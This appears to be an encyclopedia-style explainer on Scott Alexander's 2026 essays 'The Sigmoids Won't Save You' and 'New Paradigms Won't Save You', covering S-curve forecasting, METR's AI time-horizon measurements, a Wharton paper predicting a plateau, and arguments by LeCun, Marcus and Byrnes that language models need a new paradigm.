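# Scott Alexander's "The Sigmoids Won't Save You" and "New Paradigms Won't Save You"

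## The two essays and the ideas they rest on

"The Sigmoids Won't Save You" and "New Paradigms Won't Save You" are two short essays on the future of artificial intelligence (AI) that the American blogger Scott Alexander published in May 2026. In them he answers two common reasons for thinking that human-level AI, meaning AI that can match people across the whole range of mental work, is still far off. The first is that exponential growth always levels off, so AI progress may level off before machines catch up with people. The second is that today's systems rest on the wrong technology and researchers must first invent a better one. Alexander accepts that growth must level off and grants, for the sake of argument, that the technology is wrong, but he argues that neither point shows human-level AI is far off.

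Scott Alexander is the pen name of Scott Alexander Siskind, a psychiatrist in the San Francisco Bay Area. He started the blog Slate Star Codex in 2013 and has written its successor, Astral Codex Ten, since January 2021. The blogs cover medicine, science, philosophy and politics, and they became a main meeting place of the rationalist community, a loose movement devoted to clearer reasoning.

Alexander had taken sides on AI timing well before 2026. In 2022 he argued with Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of current AI, over how far language models would improve as they grew. Marcus's answer to the question in his title, *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, was "Probably so". In 2025 Alexander worked on AI 2027, a detailed scenario of AI development from a nonprofit called the AI Futures Project. The group's *About Us* page credits the content to Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland,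 Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean, and says that Alexander volunteered to rewrite it in a livelier style. He then helped with the group's blog, as he wrote in *AI Futures Blogging and AMA* on Astral Codex Ten. His collaborators also built the AI Futures Timeline Model, which the first essay says sceptics ought to have read.

Alexander's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* is dated 15 May 2026. *New Paradigms Won't Save You* followed about a week later and was online by 22 May. A reader commenting on it at Astral Codex Ten said the sigmoid post had been discussed the week before.

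In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Alexander agrees with the slogan that all exponentials eventually become sigmoids, S-shaped curves that start like exponentials and then flatten. But he objects that the slogan can't be used to date the flattening, which "doesn't necessarily happen at the exact moment you're doing your analysis". He gives three cases in which forecasters expected a trend to level off too early, concerning birth rates, solar power and, in a paper from the Wharton business school, AI. He accepts that someone who understands what drives a trend can forecast its end, but thinks anyone else should fall back on Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that a thing of unknown lifespan will last about as long again as it has lasted so far. This rule gives the present run of AI progress roughly seven more years.

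*New Paradigms Won't Save You* concerns large language models (LLMs), the neural networks behind chatbots. Developers train them to predict text, then train them further to follow instructions, reason and act. According to a popular argument, LLMs can never reach human-level intelligence, so a new paradigm is necessary, and the danger is therefore too remote to worry about. Alexander doesn't dispute the need for a new paradigm, but replies that the conclusion doesn't follow and that the argument fails "on its own terms". He applies Lindy's law to the time since the last two big advances: nine years since the transformer, the network design behind LLMs, and sixteen since modern deep learning, the broader method it belongs to. By that estimate, even someone who insists that another advance of either size is needed should give it a 25% chance of arriving within three to five years. He adds that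 AI companies will look hardest for a replacement when LLMs stop improving, and that progress may then resume from where it stalled.

Both essays are about when powerful AI may come. The titles, and phrases such as "scary level", show that Alexander fears it, but he doesn't argue here that the fear is justified, and a reader who expects advanced AI to be beneficial could accept every step of his argument. He also doesn't claim that LLMs will reach human level or that growth can continue forever.

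### Exponentials and S-curves

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. In symbols,

x(t) = x₀ · e^(kt)

where x₀ is the starting value and k the growth rate. The doubling time is ln 2 / k, or about 0.69/k. On a logarithmic chart, where each step up the vertical axis is a multiplication, an exponential is a straight line.

The standard S-curve is the logistic function:

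L(t) = K / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

K is the ceiling, which the curve approaches but never passes. The inflection point t₀ is the moment when growth begins to slow. At t₀ the exponential term equals 1, so the curve is at half its ceiling and has less than one doubling left.

Long before t₀, the exponential term in the denominator is so large that the 1 beside it can be ignored, and the formula reduces to K · e^(k(t − t₀)), an ordinary exponential. The S-curve falls below that exponential by the same fraction that it has covered of its ceiling. At 1% of the ceiling it is 1% below the exponential, a gap too small to notice, and at half the ceiling it is 50% below.

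The table follows an exponential that doubles every period, beside two S-curves with the same early growth rate and very different ceilings.

| Period | Exponential | S-curve with ceiling 1,024 (t₀ = 10) | S-curve with ceiling 16,384 (t₀ = 14) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 4 | 16.0 | 15.8 | 16.0 |
| 6 | 64.0 | 60.2 | 63.8 |
| 8 | 256 | 205 | 252 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 512 | 964 |
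| 12 | 4,096 | 819 | 3,277 |
| 14 | 16,384 | 964 | 8,192 |

Up to period 6, the three columns agree to within about 6%, even though one ceiling is sixteen times the other and the exponential has no ceiling. An observer at that point would need very precise data to tell which curve the data followed.

### METR's time horizon

The AI trend in the first essay comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), which The Indian Express's *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes as a 30-person nonprofit in Berkeley, California. METR tests AI models independently of the companies that build them. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced its best-known measure. Models reach the top of most tests within a few years, so Kwa, West and colleagues wanted a scale that would outlast any single test. They chose how long a task takes a human.

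They assembled 170 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, picking out which of four files is a shell script, takes a person three seconds. Writing a program to convert data from one format to another takes 56 minutes, and speeding up a tool for testing trading strategies takes eight hours. The researchers timed skilled professionals on most of the tasks, in more than 800 attempts totalling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times (the nth root of the product of n values). The researchers estimated the lengths of the 21 tasks that had no human timings. Each AI model then tried each task about eight times, and every attempt counted as a success or a failure.

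The last step fits a curve to each model's results:

P(success) = σ(β · (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

t is the time the task takes a human, and h and β are parameters fitted for the model. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and σ(0) is one half, so h is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. This is the model's 50% time horizon. β sets how steeply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer.

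Suppose a model has a four-hour horizon at 50% success. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon at 80% success was typically four to six times shorter, and a ratio of five would put this model's at 48 minutes. The same curve gives it about a 77% chance of success on a one-hour task, 35% on an eight-hour task and 23% on a sixteen-hour task. Some models' success rates fall more gradually as tasks get longer, which puts the two horizons further apart. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported METR's first estimates as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%.

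The function σ is a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1, because no probability can exceed 1. The S-curve that sceptics have in mind plots the horizon h against time, so the ceiling on σ has no bearing on whether AI progress will flatten.

On that second plot, Kwa and colleagues found a nearly straight line on a logarithmic scale, from two seconds for OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019 to about 110 minutes for its o3 in 2025. That is almost twelve doublings, and their fitted doubling time was about seven months. The straightness doesn't come from the method, because the horizons are estimated without using release dates, as Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, a statistical re-analysis of METR's data.

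METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where the group posts its results, gives two reasons for not fitting an S-curve to the trend. METR has seen no sign of slowing, and when only the left side of the curve is available, small changes in the data produce wildly different ceilings. The table above has the same problem. Early data that can't locate a ceiling also can't rule out a near one, so an observer at period 6 would have had no more reason to expect the doublings to go on indefinitely than to expect them to stop at 1,024. The real measurements are also far less precise than those in the table. For Claude Opus 4.5, METR later gave a central estimate of 320 minutes and a range from 170 to 729. Errors of this sort tend to push all models' horizons the same way, so Kwa and colleagues trusted the slope of the line more than any single point on it.

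The four hours in a "four-hour horizon" are how long the tasks take a person. AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster. A model with that horizon may also solve some four-hour tasks every time and others never, rather than succeeding in half of its attempts at each. METR gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at around a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

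METR's human testers were also skilled but had little background on the particular job, much like a freelancer on the first day. When Kwa and colleagues compared groups of people on repairs to METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. If that ratio held elsewhere, four hours of contractor work would take an insider less than an hour. The tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, whereas much paid work depends on other people and on unwritten goals. So an eight-hour horizon wouldn't mean that AI could take over a day of someone's job.

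Equal steps on the scale may not be equal steps in difficulty, either. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard each task is for AI from the pattern of successes and failures, then compared that difficulty with the task's length in human time. Between 2 and 30 minutes, difficulty hardly rises with length. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains and look the same on METR's chart. Their finding is about how much extra ability each doubling represents, and they don't dispute the exponential growth.

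### Scaling, paradigms and AGI

Scaling means improving AI by using more computing power, more training data and more parameters, which are the adjustable numbers inside the network. Researchers have found regular relationships, known as scaling laws, between these quantities and a model's performance. Why the laws hold is an open question, and Alexander lists it in the first essay among the things that forecasters don't understand. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, published in October 2026, he suggested that AI intelligence depends on parameters and training data much as animal intelligence depends on the number of neurons. He called this a speculative research programme.

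The word "paradigm" comes from Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, the subject of Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2019). For Kuhn, a paradigm is the shared framework that scientists in a field use to decide which questions to ask and what counts as an answer. In Slate Star Codex's *Paradigms All The Way Down*, Alexander describes a change of paradigm as scientists throwing out their predecessors' work and starting again, even if many of the old facts survive with a little translation.

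People in AI use "paradigm" more loosely than Kuhn did, for the basic technical approach behind a generation of systems, and a new approach often keeps most of the old one. LLMs are built on the transformer, a network design from 2017. The transformer is a form of deep learning, which trains networks with many layers, and deep learning is a branch of neural-network research, which began in the 1950s. In the second essay, Alexander compares this to an evolutionary tree and asks how far back human-level AI would have to branch off. A replacement for the transformer could still use most of what engineers know about deep learning, and the same data centres. A break with deep learning would be closer to what Kuhn meant, and would leave engineers less to build on.

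Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do roughly the full range of human cognitive work. Alexander doesn't define it in either essay. In the first, he refers only to a level marked "High" on a sketched graph, and in the second, he comes closest to a definition when he says the human brain qualifies as an AGI. Readers noticed the omission, and in the comments on the second essay at Astral Codex Ten, one suggested that people use the term for AI good enough to replace an average office worker at lower cost, and asked why it should matter if such a system still failed at a few odd tasks. Another replied that it matters a great deal whether people remain better at anything economically useful, and thought that existing systems already met some of the weaker definitions of AGI, or nearly did.

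## The case that AI progress will soon level off

Both sides accept that exponential growth eventually ends. To argue that AI progress will level off soon, a sceptic needs a reason to think it depends on something nearly used up. One such reason comes from the history of technology, where a long exponential often turns out to be a chain of S-curves. Engineers improve a method until there is little left to gain, then move to another with a higher ceiling. Overall progress can continue steadily for decades, but only while new methods keep arriving.

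### Growth as a chain of S-curves

In "The Sigmoids Won't Save You," published at Astral Codex Ten, Alexander gives the example of the airspeed record, which rose through three or four generations of technology. Engineers refined each one until it reached its limit. The last, the ramjet, topped out at about 3,500 km/h, and nobody had enough reason to pay for a successor. Some readers thought the example worked against him, because AI has also improved through a series of separate inventions, and past inventions don't guarantee the next one.

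Suppose each new method improves performance eightfold, which is three doublings, before it stops producing gains. A new method would then have to arrive every 21 months to sustain the seven-month doubling in METR's data. If one failed to arrive, growth would stop once engineers had exhausted the current method, however long the trend had run before.

Brian Potter's *The Origins of Efficiency* (2025), a book on how production gets cheaper, explains why each curve bends. The economist Arnold Kling summarises the pattern in a review at Econlib. A new technique performs badly at first, because fixing one problem tends to reveal others. Once a dominant design emerges, many people start improving it and progress speeds up, until few improvements are left to find. Early on, a new technique often does worse than the established one even if its ceiling is much higher, so a successor that has already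 been proposed may still be years from taking over. According to *The Long March of Process*, a review of the book in American Affairs, Potter also warns that there may be no successor. Kling places current AI on the steep part of its curve but does not establish how far away the top is.

One reader of Alexander's essay recommended Potter's book and gave the example of nails. Sichel (2021), in *The Price of Nails since 1695*, tracked their price through three technologies. Blacksmiths forged nails by hand until about 1820. Machines that cut nails from strips of iron then took over, and from the 1880s wire nails began to replace cut ones. A smith needed about a minute to make a nail, while a worker tending modern machines makes about 3,500 a minute. Between the late 1700s and the middle of the 20th century, the price of nails relative to overall consumer prices fell to about a tenth of its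 earlier level, or by roughly 1.5% a year. Their real price has risen since then, and the basic wire nail has changed little since the 1890s.

Part of the later rise in nail prices comes from more expensive metal, and part probably comes from American manufacturers turning to specialty nails under pressure from imports, which makes old and new prices hard to compare. Nail guns have also made nails cheaper to install. By contrast, Sichel mentions economist William Nordhaus's estimate that the real cost of computing fell by a factor of at least two trillion between 1850 and the early 2000s. Chains of technologies can stop after a tenfold gain or continue past a trillionfold one, so we can't tell how much AI progress is left just by knowing that it is such a chain.

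Alberto, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, argues that any stack of S-curves must eventually flatten unless new ones never run out, but concedes that stacking could keep growth close to exponential for longer than humanity survives. A forecast that AI will level off soon therefore needs evidence about AI in particular. Three researchers at the University of Pennsylvania looked for that evidence in METR's measurements.

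### The Wharton paper

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, used METR's results for 15 models, each at the frontier when it came out, from GPT-2 (February 2019) to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025). METR had considered an S-curve in its original paper but set it aside because the inflection point seemed to lie far in the future. Ge and colleagues fitted a logistic curve to the newer data and got an inflection point of 6 June 2025. On this curve, AI progress had been slowing for eight months by the paper's date, 9 February 2026.

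They also built a second model, which treats the recent gains as the work of a new technology. It splits a system's ability into two parts. Base ability comes from the size of the network, the training data and ordinary training. Reasoning ability comes from training a model to work through a problem in steps before it answers, as OpenAI did with its o1 models from September 2024. The formula is

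h = γ₁ · b(d) · (1 + γ₂ · r(d))

where h is the time horizon and d the release date. The functions b and r are logistic curves that rise from 0 to 1, for base and reasoning ability, and γ₁ and γ₂ set their scale. In a model without reasoning, r is zero and the bracket equals 1. Ge and colleagues multiply the two parts because reasoning can't exist without a strong base model and makes a strong base model much more useful.

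Their fit put the inflection point for base ability at 21 November 2024 and for reasoning at 6 June 2026. In their interpretation, base ability grew exponentially while companies could keep adding data and enlarging their models, then flattened as the cost became prohibitive. Reasoning arrived at about that time and kept the total rising. Technologies tend to improve fastest when they are new, so on this view the rapid gains since 2024 are typical of a young technology and should fade as it matures. At the inflection point for reasoning, r is one half, so the bracket has grown to 1 + γ₂/2 on its way to 1 + γ₂, which leaves less than one further doubling to come from reasoning.

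Ge and colleagues then compared how closely five curves fit the 15 horizons. The errors are in squared minutes, so the last column below gives the square root, which is a typical miss in minutes.

| Curve | What the fit tried to match | Mean squared error | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single logistic curve | Horizons in minutes | 27.37 | 5 minutes |
| Base and reasoning, both logistic | Success or failure on tasks | 203.69 | 14 minutes |
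| METR's exponential | Logarithms of the horizons | 339.93 | 18 minutes |
| Base and reasoning, both splines (flexible curves) | Success or failure on tasks | 511.80 | 23 minutes |
| Base and reasoning, both exponential | Success or failure on tasks | 2,874.67 | 54 minutes |

The single logistic curve has a twelfth of the error of METR's exponential, but Ge and colleagues say the two aren't comparable. They fitted the logistic curve by minimising the error shown in the table, whereas METR fitted its exponential by minimising errors in the logarithms of the minutes. An exponential fitted to the minutes themselves would have scored better. The logistic curve also has three adjustable parameters, one more than the exponential. Because Ge and colleagues scored every curve on the same AI models they had fitted it to, the table doesn't test how well any curve forecasts.

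Among the three two-part models, which share a fitting method, the logistic version has by far the smallest error. Ge and colleagues take this as a sign that levelling off is more plausible than exponential growth. This is weak evidence, because their exponential version has three times the error of METR's plain exponential, so the comparison is little help in judging the trend METR proposed.

### Three S-curves multiplied together

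Ge and colleagues also proved a theorem about what happens when several S-curves multiply. In a simplified form of their model, n technologies have inflection points spaced evenly, a distance α apart:

f(x) = σ(x − α) · σ(x − 2α) · … · σ(x − nα), with α at least 2

Here x is time and σ is the logistic function with a ceiling of 1. Before the first inflection point, f grows like e^(nx). Between the first and the last, it keeps growing, but at a falling percentage rate. After the last, f is at least a quarter of its ceiling, so it can double at most twice more.

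The reason is easiest to see from growth rates. When quantities multiply, their growth rates add. The growth rate of each factor is 1 − σ, which is close to 1 long before the factor's inflection point, exactly one half at it, and close to 0 long after. So the growth rate of the whole product is roughly the number of technologies that haven't yet matured. With three technologies and α = 6, the inflection points fall at 6, 12 and 18:

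| Time x | Technologies still growing fast | Growth rate of the product | Doubling time | Share of the final ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Three | 3.00 | 0.23 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| 9 | Two | 2.00 | 0.35 | 6 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 15 | One | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.05 |
| 21 | None | 0.05 | Less than one doubling left | 0.95 |

On a logarithmic chart, this is a line that gets less steep in three steps and then goes flat. METR's data show no such steps. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which re-estimated the trend with more tasks, found a doubling time of 196 days over the whole period since 2019 but 131 days for models released since 2023, so growth had become faster.

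The mismatch comes from a simplification in the theorem. In the product above, all three technologies grow from the beginning, including any that nobody has invented yet. But in the model that Ge and colleagues fitted to the data, the reasoning factor, 1 + γ₂ · r, stays at 1 until reasoning models appear, then climbs and levels off, so the total can speed up before it slows down.

Both versions fix the number of technologies in advance, and the plateau follows from that choice. In the example, growth ends soon after x = 18 because there are only three technologies. If a fourth had its inflection point at 24, the growth rate at x = 21 would be 1.00 instead of 0.05. The theorem can't show whether a fourth is coming. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that their model assumes progress will plateau unless there are significant breakthroughs, and they leave it to people who know the field to judge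 whether another one on the scale of reasoning is likely. They interpret METR's exponential as assuming that breakthroughs will keep coming as they have in the past decade.

### Why early data can't locate a ceiling

The inflection date of 6 June 2025 comes from the single logistic curve and doesn't depend on counting technologies. It has a separate weakness, which a little algebra brings out. Far below its ceiling K, a logistic curve with growth rate k and inflection point t₀ is almost the same as the exponential

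K · e^(k(t − t₀)) = (K · e^(−k·t₀)) · e^(kt)

Data from this stretch can determine the growth rate k and the product K · e^(−k·t₀), but not K and t₀ separately. Doubling the ceiling and moving the inflection point one doubling time later gives the same early curve. For the two S-curves compared earlier, which double once per period, the products are 1,024/2¹⁰ and 16,384/2¹⁴, which both equal 1.

The ceiling of an S-curve shows up in the data only as a shortfall from an exponential, and that shortfall is small until late. One model's time horizon is often uncertain by a factor of two in either direction, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), and an S-curve doesn't fall a factor of two below the exponential until its inflection point. Combining many models can reveal a smaller shortfall, but this helps less than it would if the models didn't share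 some of the same errors.

Ge and colleagues nevertheless got a date precise to the day. That date depends heavily on their decision to fit the curve to minutes instead of logarithms of minutes. METR put GPT-4's horizon at 5.4 minutes and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's at 173 minutes. If a curve is 50% too low for both, it misses GPT-4 by 2.7 minutes, for a squared error of about 7, and Codex-Max by 86.5 minutes, for a squared error of about 7,500. The same proportional mistake counts about a thousand times as much for the newer model. GPT-2's horizon was two seconds, so a curve could put it at a millionth of a second and add almost nothing to the total squared error. With logarithms, a 50% miss would count equally for every model.

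Logarithms are a better choice than minutes for fitting METR's time horizons, because METR's uncertainty is proportional (a factor of two) rather than a fixed number of minutes. This outweighs a possible argument for fitting minutes, that long tasks are the ones that matter economically. *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, by the research group Epoch AI, also takes logarithms of the horizons, to put progress on a roughly linear scale.

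When the curve is fitted to horizons in minutes, the last few models largely determine its shape. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 56 minutes in February 2025. OpenAI's o3 reached 94 in April, xAI's Grok 4 reached 109 in July, GPT-5 reached 138 in August and Codex-Max reached 173 in November. An exponential drawn from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Codex-Max would pass through about 69 minutes at o3, 99 at Grok 4 and 112 at GPT-5. The measured values are all higher, which makes the path appear to bend over. But METR's ranges are 48 to 165 minutes for o3, 48 to 235 for Grok 4 and 68 to 281 for GPT-5. The exponential falls well within all three, so the bend could easily be noise.

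### Claude Opus 4.6

Ge and colleagues don't state the ceiling of their logistic curve, but their data allow an estimate. The curve reaches half its ceiling on 6 June 2025. METR estimates 94 minutes for o3, released seven weeks before that date, and 109 minutes for Grok 4, released five weeks after it. Half the ceiling is therefore a little over 100 minutes, and the full ceiling is about 205 minutes, or just under three and a half hours.

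On 19 December 2025, seven weeks before the date on the paper, METR posted a result for Claude Opus 4.5 that was already above that level. METR's central estimate was 289 minutes on the same set of tasks that Ge and colleagues used. The range was 110 to 1,268 minutes, so this one result didn't rule out the ceiling.

On 20 February 2026, eleven days after the date on the paper, METR added Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex. Alexander's chart marks "the next AI model" with a star but doesn't name it. It is probably Opus 4.6, whose result was the more striking. In *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) gives METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 as 12 hours, about three and a half times the ceiling, with a range from 5 to 66 hours.

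METR had changed its task set in the meantime, from 170 tasks to 228, so the two figures aren't on quite the same scale. Recent models scored higher on the new set, with Opus 4.5's horizon rising by 11%, o3's by 29% and GPT-5's by 55%. Raising the ceiling by 55% brings it to about 5 hours 20 minutes, still less than half of what METR measured for Opus 4.6.

The 12-hour estimate is very uncertain. None of METR's tasks takes a person more than about 30 hours, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest ones, so few tasks were left that could show the limit of its ability. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have moved the estimate, then about 14.5 hours, to 8 or 20. In March METR corrected a statistical mistake that had inflated recent results by up to a fifth, then tried several other ways of calculating the estimate.

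| Estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| METR's corrected figure | 11 h 59 min |
| All tasks under 15 minutes counted as solved | about 9 h |
| Adjusted for errors in task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for errors in task lengths | 5 h 20 min |

A few careless failures on easy tasks make the fitted success curve slope more gently, so it reaches 50% at a longer task length. When METR replaced those failures with successes, the curve became steeper and crossed 50% at a shorter length, so the horizon fell even though more tasks counted as solved.

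The adjustment for task lengths addresses another bias. People had timed only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR estimated how long the others would take. The longest estimates are more likely to be too high than too low, which inflates the horizons of the strongest models. METR considers the size of the adjustment very uncertain.

About 15% of the tasks are public, so a model could have seen them in training. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on them, and METR found no sign of memorisation in simple checks. METR thinks Opus 4.6 did well on the public tasks because several are optimisation problems, which the model is good at.

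The lowest estimate in the table is about equal to the raised ceiling, but getting them to match requires using only the private tasks, accepting the full adjustment for task lengths, and raising the ceiling by the largest amount seen in any recent model. With more ordinary choices, Opus 4.6 is well above the ceiling. The single logistic curve was very probably wrong, in the way the algebra showed it could be. A new logistic curve that passed through 12 hours would need a ceiling above 12 hours and an inflection point above six. METR's figures first reached about six hours with GPT-5.2, released by OpenAI in December 2025. Adding one more model to the data would thus move the inflection point by about half a year.

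The two-part model holds up better. Its projection stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026, so a result from February can't distinguish between them. Opus 4.6 was well ahead of both. A seven-month doubling from o3's 94 minutes gives between four and five hours by February 2026, or about six after allowing for the new tasks. Only models released after the two projections diverge can show whether the predicted slowdown in reasoning occurs.

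Alexander gives the paper first place in his "Sigmoid Misidentification Hall Of Fame" and writes that the team "predicted that the likely future trajectory" was a plateau. That overstates the paper's claim, since Ge and colleagues say that they aren't trying to make a rigorous forecast, that continued exponential growth is plausible, and that they mean to offer an alternative rather than a definitive rebuttal. They also ask forecasters to check which models predicted best as new data arrive.

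Other passages in the paper make Alexander's interpretation understandable. The abstract states that the data don't support exponential growth even over short periods, and the conclusion describes progress as "plateauing or possibly linear". The version for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning has a firmer title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, though its abstract still says the paper isn't making a rigorous forecast. The paper's evidence is much stronger for the modest claim that 15 noisy measurements couldn't rule out a plateau than for the new title.

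## The case that language models cannot become AGI

Ge and colleagues left it to others to judge whether another breakthrough as large as reasoning is coming. Some critics of LLMs think AGI can't arrive without one, because LLMs lack an ability that more training of the same kind will never give them. These critics could be right even if METR's time horizons kept doubling for years.

The critics disagree about which ability language models lack, and several of them don't conclude that AGI is far away, which is the claim Alexander disputes.

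### Predicting text and predicting the world

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, accepts that LLMs are useful and that people will pay for them. But when asked in an interview for Gamble's *AI for the Real World* whether LLMs will lead to human-level intelligence, he answered "Absolutely no."

An LLM learns by predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word. LeCun thinks this teaches a system about language but very little about the physical world. At the RAISE Summit in July 2026 he called LLMs "completely useless, essentially" for video and industrial sensor data, according to French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE*. He blamed this weakness for the lack of fully self-driving cars and household robots. But the weakness could also come from a shortage of good training data. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The next big breakthrough will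 be AIs learning on the job*, notes that models are initially trained on much less high-quality visual data than text. More data might therefore help without a new architecture.

It is hard to predict video the way LLMs predict text. A language model can give a probability to every token in its vocabulary, perhaps 100,000 of them, but nobody can list every possible next frame of a video. Most of the differences between those frames also don't matter. In footage of a car on a tree-lined road, the car's position a second later is important and fairly predictable, while the movement of each leaf is neither.

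LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which he introduced in 2022. It predicts a summary of the next scene instead of the scene itself. In simplified form, a network called the encoder, E, turns the present scene x and the later scene y into lists of numbers. A second network, the predictor P, starts from the list for x and an action a, and estimates the list for y. Training reduces the error

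‖P(E(x), a) − E(y)‖²

The encoder can leave out the leaves because the system never has to redraw the picture. But an encoder that turned every scene into the same list would reduce the error to zero without learning anything, so training needs an extra rule that makes the encoder produce different lists for different scenes.

LeCun uses "world model" to mean a system that predicts the result of an action, and he told an audience at Brown University (2026) that such a model can be used for planning. A robot could use the model to predict the results of many possible actions, then pick the action whose predicted result is closest to its goal.

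LeCun's company, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs, has raised $1.03 billion to build world models. Its chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, warned in Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding* that it is starting with fundamental research and won't have a product in three months. The company wants to work with manufacturers, biomedical firms and robot makers, and eventually to build a "universal world model" as the basis for general intelligence. The News International's *Yann LeCun's 'world model' AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence* reports that LeCun has set no date for even the first model. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reports that research from his circle in May 2026 gave the method some theoretical support but also found that current JEPA models are brittle. His criticism of LLMs is therefore better supported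 so far than his proposed replacement for them.

LeCun accepts deep learning, since JEPA is a form of it, but rejects the recent step from deep learning to LLMs. AMI's public position is also milder than some of his speeches. According to Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *AMI Labs ou l'ambition d'une IA qui comprend le monde*, the company presents world models as a complement to LLMs for more complex tasks.

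### Unreliability and symbols

Gary Marcus objects to an older and broader idea, that neural networks alone can reach general intelligence. He has argued against it for more than twenty years, according to Infobae's *"La gran mentira" de la IA* (2026). The rival tradition is symbolic AI, in which programmers write the rules of reasoning by hand. It dominated the 1980s through expert systems, programs that stored a specialist's knowledge as rules. These programs couldn't learn on their own and broke down in cases their rules didn't cover. Neural networks learn from examples and can attempt almost anything, but they produce plausible answers that aren't always true.

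Marcus wants to combine the two, with networks recognising patterns and symbolic programs helping with planning and reasoning. In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, he cites a Tufts University experiment on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack from one peg to another without putting a larger piece on a smaller one. Three pieces take at least 7 moves and four take at least 15. A hybrid with a symbolic planner solved the three-piece version 95% of the time, against 34% for the best purely neural robot-control model. On a four-piece version that neither system had practised, the hybrid succeeded 78% of the time and the neural models always failed.

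The puzzle suits a planner unusually well because its rules are few and exact. In messier work, somebody or something has to supply the rules, which was the problem with expert systems. An LLM can also write a short program that solves the puzzle for any number of pieces. Marcus, who credits symbolic tools with much of AI's recent progress, would count this as a success for symbolic AI, while others would call it an LLM using a tool. If LLMs with tools reached AGI, both sides could claim to have been right.

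In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus calls reliability the key problem with generative AI and objects that METR's best-known chart requires only 50% success. Even a small error rate can spoil a long job in which every step has to be correct. A model that got each step right 97% of the time, and made its mistakes at random, would complete five steps without an error about 86% of the time, but fifty steps only about 22% of the time. Symbolic tools can catch some mistakes, though Marcus expects them to work best in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the result.

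Marcus gives no date for AGI. In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity* (2026), he says superintelligence will come someday but "most likely not this decade". By superintelligence he means something well beyond AGI, and he thinks AGI itself must match the best human experts. Of ten tests he set for AGI, he thought current systems could pass at most two. Even so, "not this decade" is compatible with AGI in the early 2030s.

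### Learning after training

When a company releases an LLM, it freezes the model's parameters. Anything new has to fit in the context window, the stretch of text that the model can use at one time. In *I don't think we are close to "AI scientists"*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee describes giving ChatGPT nine paragraphs of an unpublished essay he wrote in 2012. ChatGPT named him as the author but couldn't explain how it knew. Lee compares this ability to human intuition, but says that people add to their intuition every day, while an LLM gains almost none after training.

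Leaving training switched on isn't a simple solution, because a network that learns new material can abruptly lose what it knew before. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* describes it as being as inevitable in modern LLMs as it was in the tiny networks where researchers found it more than 35 years ago. Human brains avoid it, partly by dividing learning among several systems.

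Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training who researches AI safety at the Astera Institute, thinks this limit is fundamental. In *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, Byrnes (2026) imagines an LLM-style network that watches another program learn the video game Breakout. The program plays very badly at first and improves over a million rounds by adjusting its weights. The network's own weights are then frozen, and it must imitate that whole process of improvement. Byrnes calls this impossible, because the network can't change its weights as the program did and can only process a longer and longer record of the game.

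Byrnes also proposes an experiment that nobody has run. Researchers would train an LLM on text with all trace of linear algebra removed, then put linear algebra textbooks in its context window and ask it to go beyond them. He predicts that the LLM would fail. The concepts in linear algebra build on one another, and a reader can't understand eigenvectors without first understanding matrices. A human student has weeks to learn them, and her brain changes throughout. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it has a fixed number of consecutive steps to make sense of the textbook before it produces each token.

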